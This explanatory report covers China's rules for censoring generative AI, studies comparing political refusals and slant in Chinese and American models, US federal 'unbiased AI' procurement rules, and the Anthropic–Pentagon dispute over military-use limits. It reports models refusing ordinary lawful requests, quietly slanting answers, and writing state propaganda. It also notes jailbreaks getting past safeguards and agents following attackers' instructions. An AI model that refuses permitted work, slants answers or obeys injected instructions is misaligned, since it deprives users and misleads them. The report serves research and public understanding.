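The main rules are in China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also prohibits obscenity and requires measures against discrimination by sex, race, religion and other characteristics, so it combines political censorship with rules that would be familiar in many democracies.

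Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources and to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The practical details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, eight of them classed as violations of the core socialist values. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, a developer must check a random sample, and may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer must sample the data again and filter all the remaining data.

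The standard also describes how an assessor can check the result. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of prohibited content. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

The 5% limit could exclude much more than the prohibited text. If an assessor decided that 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed China's image, the developer would have to leave out the whole newspaper, including its football reports. Developers must also combine foreign and domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard does not define "reasonable". Both rules favour domestic sources, whose content the state already controls, and so probably strengthen the effect that Waight and colleagues found.

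TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version of the 2025 standard in 2024. That version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, also prohibited training on any information that the authorities had blocked. The requirements of the 2025 standard don't repeat this prohibition. China finalised a separate standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had not found a public copy of the final standard's full text when it published its translation of the draft that November.

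### Post-training for the official tests

Developers also have to train a model's answers, because filtering the data doesn't determine how the model will answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Some prohibited material always gets through, and a model can combine harmless facts into a prohibited answer. Under the 2025 standard, developers should treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with data that trained staff have labelled for the 31 risks.

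The developer then has to test the model. Three tests matter most here:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500, covering political content and discrimination | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
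| Questions to answer | At least 500, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | At least 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would do very well on the second test but fail the third. The developer has to train the model to distinguish the questions it must refuse from the ones it may answer, and to answer the permitted ones acceptably. A model could pass all three tests by giving the official account of China's political system and refusing to discuss how to change it. Users would notice the refusals, but they might not notice that the fluent answers were one-sided.

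Post-training continues after the service opens. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model with further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Over time, the model should learn to avoid the kinds of illegal output it has produced in public.

It is unclear how strictly companies follow these requirements. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were also among the organisations that drafted the standard, so they helped write the tests they must pass.

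### Filters on the service

A 90% pass rate means that up to one in ten answers to the test questions may still contain prohibited content. To catch what the model's training misses, the standard also requires providers to screen what users type, using keyword lists and classification models (programs that sort text into categories), and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The assessment method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under the core socialist values. A company can add a new protest slogan to such a list much faster than it can retrain a model.

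TC260's 2024 version required providers to take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who entered prohibited text three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set the limit, as long as it tells its users.

When a model runs on a phone or another device instead of the company's servers, the provider must include filtering software that checks the model's output against a keyword library and keeps a log. The provider must also update the library when the device connects to the internet.

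### Approval and enforcement

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". TC260's document lets the provider assess its own service or hire someone else to do it. The provider then submits a report signed by its legal representative and by the people responsible for the assessment and for legal compliance. Under Article 19, the provider must also explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work if inspectors ask.

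An April 2023 draft was stricter than the final rules. It would have required a government safety review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), The Decoder reported. The final rules limit the review to services for the public and call for companies to take effective measures, while the draft required results in every case.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces the rules partly through campaigns. One that began in April 2026 first targeted providers' failure to file their models, weak filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content, and "data poisoning", the planting of misleading material in training data. The regulator reported in July 2026 that, in the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of illegal content and took down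 nine open-source datasets. In Zhejiang province, they ordered safer training text and repeated model testing. The regulator also reported that Huawei began checking for filings in its app store, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek added software to detect suspicious samples during data collection.

The campaign then moved on to fake news, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the state news agency, reports that 5.61 million pieces of content were removed. ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, four of the largest chatbot services, had tightened their review of training data and output.

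These totals don't measure political censorship, because neither report separates political content from fraud or pornography. Xinhua's examples are of fake celebrities and sexual material. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Still, the same inspectors and reporting duties are used to police political content as well as fraud and pornography, and a company that has to file its model before launch has good reason to be careful about politics.

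The government is also revising its general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of the new *Measures for the Management of Internet Information Services* (2026), open for comment until August 2, 2026, would require everyone who provides or supervises such services to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. Staff would have to keep to the "correct political direction". Prohibited content would include material that incites illegal demonstrations or denies the deeds of heroes and martyrs. The draft would also prohibit knowingly helping others to obtain information that the authorities had lawfully blocked. A new section on AI would prohibit providers from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or to evade supervision, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai (2026). CCTV News (2026) reports that providers of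 any internet service able to influence public opinion would have to carry out a security assessment, whether or not the service uses AI.

### What survives a download

If a company in Brazil downloads the weights of a Chinese model and runs them on its own servers, it gets the effects of the model's training but not the developer's filters. The table applies this distinction to each of the five routes.

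| Route | Where the effect is | In the downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State media and censorship | Weights | Remains |
| Legal duties on training data | Weights | Remains |
| Post-training for official tests | Weights | Remains unless the new owner retrains the model |
| Filters on the service | Separate software and staff | Gone |
| Approval before release | Permission to serve the Chinese public | Irrelevant abroad, though changes made to pass remain |

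The Chinese rules make it hard for a developer to keep the restrictions out of the model's weights. Under the 2025 standard, the tests cover the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet the 90% requirement by putting a strict filter around an unrestricted model. If the developer offers the same model to the Chinese public and as a download, foreign users also get the restrictions that were trained into it to pass the tests.

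The developer could get around this by training a less restricted version for foreign users, because the Interim Measures don't apply to models that it never offers to the public in China. That would take extra work, and the version would still have learned from the same Chinese-language web.

If the Brazilian company uses the Chinese company's service instead of running the weights itself, its customers' questions go to a server in China, where the developer can filter both the questions and the answers.

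If the new owner trains the model further, some restrictions should be easier to remove than others. If the model was trained on accounts of an event and then trained to refuse questions about it, new examples of good answers may be enough. If the developer filtered out nearly every independent account of the event, the model has little independent information to draw on, and the new owner has to supply the missing text. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training material without making the model worse.

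To find out where a restriction is, a tester can put the same question to the developer's own chatbot and to a downloaded copy of the same model. If only the chatbot refuses, the cause is probably a filter or hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. If both refuse, the restriction is in the model's weights. A tester who uses only the chatbot can't distinguish these cases, and may blame the model for a refusal that foreign companies running their own copies would never see.

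## What tests of models from different countries show

Given the rules that Chinese developers must follow, we would expect their models to avoid questions about Chinese politics, or slant the answers, more than foreign models do. Tests mostly confirm this. But the gap varies widely with the model, the language and the kind of request, and some comparisons include too few models to support firm conclusions about Chinese models in general.

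### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models, 100 times each. The questions covered subjects that the Chinese government had censored or that were politically awkward for it. Pan and Xu took these subjects from censored discussions on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Seven of the models dated from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated from 2025.

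When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was only about 8%, within the American range.

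Some wrong answers disputed the question. One model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China described him as an activist. Another explained internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The third model may have made up its answer because its training data contained almost nothing about Liu, rather than as deliberate censorship.

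If Chinese models did worse for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker engineering or different customers, they should do worse on harmless subjects too. But Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap in refusals on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that people in China can read about through Baidu's censored search engine. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so the Chinese-language text in the training data probably explains only part of the gap.

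ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The timing fits the theory that the rules cause the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause. Chinese and American developers also differ in their data, staff and markets, and a comparison at one point in time can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the laws.

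The refusals sometimes affected people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

### Changing only the place

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided many of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with something peaceful and lawful, then made versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Three versions concerned the same minimum-wage policy in different places: Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

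A model that is cautious about politics in general should treat all three alike. If it helps the citizen in Lyon and refuses the one in Guangzhou, general caution can't explain the difference. Neither can the model's size or engineering quality, because the same model received both requests.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted, with some requests supporting the government and others opposing it. In half of the requests the citizen wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, and in the other half only to research and write something alone. With 18 topics, this made 216 political requests. The models were much newer than most of Pan and Xu's. The Chinese ones were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study also included one small open-weight model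 from each country.

The table gives the share of the English-language requests that each group refused.

| Models | Chinese cities | Foreign cities | Invented towns | Organising others | Working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

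The Chinese models' refusal rate was about 62 percentage points higher when a request was set in China than when it was set in a foreign country. Kimi, for instance, gave a Canadian petitioner a practical plan for collecting signatures, but when the request involved Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The last two columns test a theory about Chinese censorship. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often leave criticism of the government alone, even harsh criticism, but remove posts that could help people act together. Rulers can learn from criticism what is going wrong, but an organised crowd can threaten them. The Chinese models' refusals followed a similar pattern. Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27.1 points, while opposing the government raised them by 15.0.

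The models even refused more requests to organise people in support of the government (53.7%) than requests from someone working alone to criticise it (41.7%). Organising raised refusals by only 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive, so the refusals weren't simply a response to organising.

Still, 41.7% is a high refusal rate for a kind of speech that, according to the theory, censors often tolerate. The models could usually tell the two kinds of request apart. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. Developers may have made their models refuse too much because a prohibited answer would harm them more than an unnecessary refusal, but the experiment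 can't rule out other explanations, such as a side effect of ordinary safety training.

The American models showed smaller versions of both effects. They refused 22.9% of requests about China but almost none about other foreign places or invented ones. Their refusal rate rose by about 22 percentage points when a request involved organising against the government, and by 7 points when it involved organising in support of it. Liu and colleagues don't establish why. This may be because developers train models to avoid putting users in danger, and organising a protest is more dangerous in Wuhan than in Lyon. That could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals.

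When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, the effect of organising was almost the same (29.2 points), but the effect of the place fell to about 20 points. The models also avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals made the effect of the place larger, though still smaller than in English.

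Liu and colleagues also compared models by country, which is the more usual approach. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and suppressing the opposition, with 58 similarly harmful nonpolitical ones. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", and about a quarter of them would produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Chinese models as a group, though the place experiment is still strong evidence about the models it tested.

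The place experiment shows that these models treat China differently, but not that Chinese law is the cause. It also doesn't establish whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter on the developer's servers. Another limit is that AI reviewers sorted the answers, although they agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample of 480.

### How models describe public figures

Counting refusals misses slant in the answers a model does give. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures. The prompts gave no sign that the study was about politics. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale. The team tested each model in up to six languages, depending on which it supported.

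The clearest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

However, Buyl and colleagues found that the models' ratings differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second scale, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for only 11.3%. The models furthest towards the conservative end of the first scale were Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia.

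American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. The US government wants open models "founded on American values", but these companies' models lean in different directions even though the companies work under the same federal laws. Chinese models also varied. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to figures who support the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was relatively favourable to those who support China and Russia.

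Buyl and colleagues don't treat any of these positions as neutral, and they didn't try to find out what caused the differences. Western figures are overrepresented on their list, and an AI model assigned the political labels without a systematic human check. All 19 models are now about two years old, so the results are better evidence that models differ by country and company than of where any company's current model stands.

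### From refusing to reframing

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers without that warning. They tested nine small open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese, all released between August 2024 and January 2026. The main test used 200 images related to sensitive subjects, such as the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They also asked about some of the subjects by name, without a picture. An AI judge decided whether each of the 21,708 answers was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's account.

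Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. From the oldest to the newest, the share of answers that promoted the official account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%, so someone who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open. The nine models' answers included descriptions of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade and of a detention facility as a vocational training centre. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of the answers that promoted the official account.

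Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically (p = 0.083), and the models also differ in size and design. Some of the increase might come from better recognition of the subjects, since a model that doesn't recognise a detention camp can't repeat the official account of it.

Chinese models promoted the official account in 12.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the two foreign models, from Meta and the French company Mistral. This difference was not statistically significant across models once the team corrected for testing several hypotheses, and its size depended heavily on which AI judge they used. Language had a more consistent effect. Every model promoted the official account more often in Chinese than in English, and the overall rates were 16.0% and 5.9%. This agrees with what Waight and colleagues found for American chatbots. The true rates are probably higher, because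 the AI judges missed more than half of the cases that a majority of human reviewers identified in a sample, though the reviewers often disagreed with each other.

The official account can also appear in answers about other countries. For example, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that when Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia views the international order, part of its answer was about China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. Across the ten topics where this happened most, Kimi inserted party framing into 24% of its answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

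### Taiwan and the choice of a correct answer

Tests of political slant depend on what the tester considers correct, and this can matter a lot for questions about Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and in the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwan uses. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max failed every one. The other results don't divide neatly by country. Mistral Large 3, a French model, passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five and six.

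Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and did most of the scoring. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). An answer that presented both sides' claims without endorsing either could fail, so the score partly measures agreement with one side of a dispute.

DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that its developer may have trained it to spread propaganda to foreigners, but admits that this is speculative. The two scores differ by only four questions, and a simpler possible explanation is that traditional characters lead a model to draw more on text from Taiwan. Ko didn't test the simplified characters that mainland China uses.

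### Writing posts for state campaigns

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would produce propaganda on request. The system collects claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It keeps those that would do serious harm if people wrongly believed them and drops any that a fact-check finds true. The researchers then ask models to write social media posts promoting the claims, without telling them the source.

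In July 2026, the 17 models' compliance rates ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. Ministral often made the claims worse by inventing details. A democratic home country did not guarantee that a model would refuse to help an autocracy's campaign. Rates for American models ranged from 9.0% to 78.3%, and rates for Chinese models from 25.3% to 75.6%.

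A model may have a low rate because it detects manipulation or because it avoids politics in general. Quelle and colleagues therefore also asked the models for posts about harmless political facts and posts with well-founded criticisms of China, such as over the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the compliance rates for six of the models.

| Model | Country | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
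| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 91% | 96% | 98% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for two thirds of the state-backed claims but for fewer than a fifth of the criticisms of China. Kimi K3 also avoided criticism of China, and in 55 of 200 cases a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked the request. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was the exception, writing 92% of the posts critical of China. So a Chinese developer can evidently release a model with little of this censorship, at least for requests in English.

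The benchmark uses only English. An AI model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time. Some of the state-backed claims are predictions or opinions that nobody can show to be false. The benchmark measures how willing a model is to write a post, not whether the post would persuade anyone.

### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this result came from a set of politically sensitive questions. CAISI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the absolute difference could be small.

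CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates". CAISI is therefore not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but its finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

A later CAISI evaluation found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Liu and colleagues asked a group of Chinese models, including a newer Kimi, for help with political activity and found frequent refusals even in English. A model that answers questions fairly freely in English may therefore still refuse to help someone organise.

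The newest Chinese models have received less official scrutiny of this kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, has no test of censorship or political narratives. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, focused on hacking. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. He pointed out that the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points.

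CAISI also tests whether models will help with crimes and attacks, which has little to do with their politics. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of such requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. American models complied with 8%. Anthropic cited these figures against Chinese laboratories.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, makes the comparison between countries less clear. It refused most malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Its weights are also open, so anyone who runs their own copy can remove its safeguards.

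### From answers to actions

Tests show that many Chinese models withhold or distort information about Chinese politics more often than most American models do, and that the gap is largest on subjects the Chinese government censors. They also show that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its other political leanings or its willingness to write propaganda.

These results apply only to the models tested, and a new version can behave differently. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an open DeepSeek model generated a claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that researchers had distilled from it generated text stating that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model therefore can't assume it knows whether its own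 version has inherited the censorship.

The tests are also limited evidence of what models will do as agents, carrying out tasks with software instead of answering questions. GLM-5.2 mostly refused when CAISI openly asked for help with malicious hacking. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws, with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI did test whether outsiders could hijack agents, and found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. This security weakness doesn't show that the agent would favour the Chinese government.

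None of these researchers tested a model being used by a ministry, police force or army. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often refuse to help a citizen organise a petition in China. They didn't test whether the same models would help police identify everyone who signed it, or whether American models would do so for an American agency.

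## How democratic governments influence what AI models will do

China's government regulates in detail what models may tell the public. The United States is a democracy where companies build most frontier models, but its government has not always left the models' values to those companies and their customers. Since July 2025 it has set political conditions on the language models it buys and tried to force one developer to drop its limits on military use. Developers have also changed their models' politics without any government telling them to.

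### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

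Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Developers can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Read literally, this rule would let a company sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

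The order isn't neutral about what counts as dogma. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, objects to concepts including unconscious bias and systemic racism, and names no right-wing ideology. Brookings questioned what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. The guidance that followed in December 2025 repeats the neutrality principle but omits "such as DEI".

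Trump's executive order on "woke" AI binds federal agencies, including the military departments, and affects developers only through their federal contracts. Under the order, the government should be cautious about regulating how models sold to private customers work. Trump nevertheless encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025), though this had no legal force.

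*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the White House budget director, requires an agency buying a model to ask the seller for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested it, guidance for users, and a way to report output that violates the principles. If the agency wants more assurance, it can ask about post-training, system prompts, filters, tests that compare answers to paired political questions, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

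Unlike China's 2025 standard, the memorandum contains no question bank, pass rate or list of forbidden subjects. American officials mostly judge a model from documents its developer wrote. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must change only "to the extent practicable" or before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

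So far, the clearest effects are on procurement paperwork. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting staff to put both principles into all new orders for language models. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

It is much harder to tell whether the order has changed any model's answers. Developers seldom explain why a new version answers a political question differently, and American models differed in their political leanings before the order. A developer that sells the same model to everyone might change it for the public too in order to keep its federal customers. Or it could build a separate model for the government, as Anthropic has done with Claude Gov.

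### Anthropic's limits on military use

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Department was using Claude for.

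In late 2025 the Department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection.

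Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". This is also an argument from democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The Department also had a practical worry. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, Anthropic said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a vital supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

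Anthropic didn't dispute that the Department could go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department's work to another supplier.

### The measures against the company

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how the company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

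Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to make the transition. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had cut off access or begun to.

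In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The older law defines this as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael set out the case in four pages, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press.

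The evidence for the first claim was weak. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about draft contract language, "I think we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The Department still reaffirmed the designation on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

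### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the case under the defence-only statute went to Lin's court in San Francisco, while the case under the 2018 statute, which covers purchasing across the federal government, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and issued a final ruling on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a disagreement over contract terms. She struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law, and barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded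 his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. It upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude presented a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority opinion mentions the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

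That reasoning could apply to more than contracts. Anthropic's two limits were promises by a customer that Claude didn't enforce. If a judge also accepts that a model's refusals are a security risk, the government would have grounds to exclude a supplier because of how it trained its model. A developer that wants military business would then have a reason to train a model that never refuses an order.

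Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even ones that have shown no hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies can use Claude and contractors can do other business with Anthropic.

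### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, quoted in the district court's order, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His opinion is not strong evidence about what the contract says, because OpenAI is a competitor and Anthropic had lost its own contract that day.

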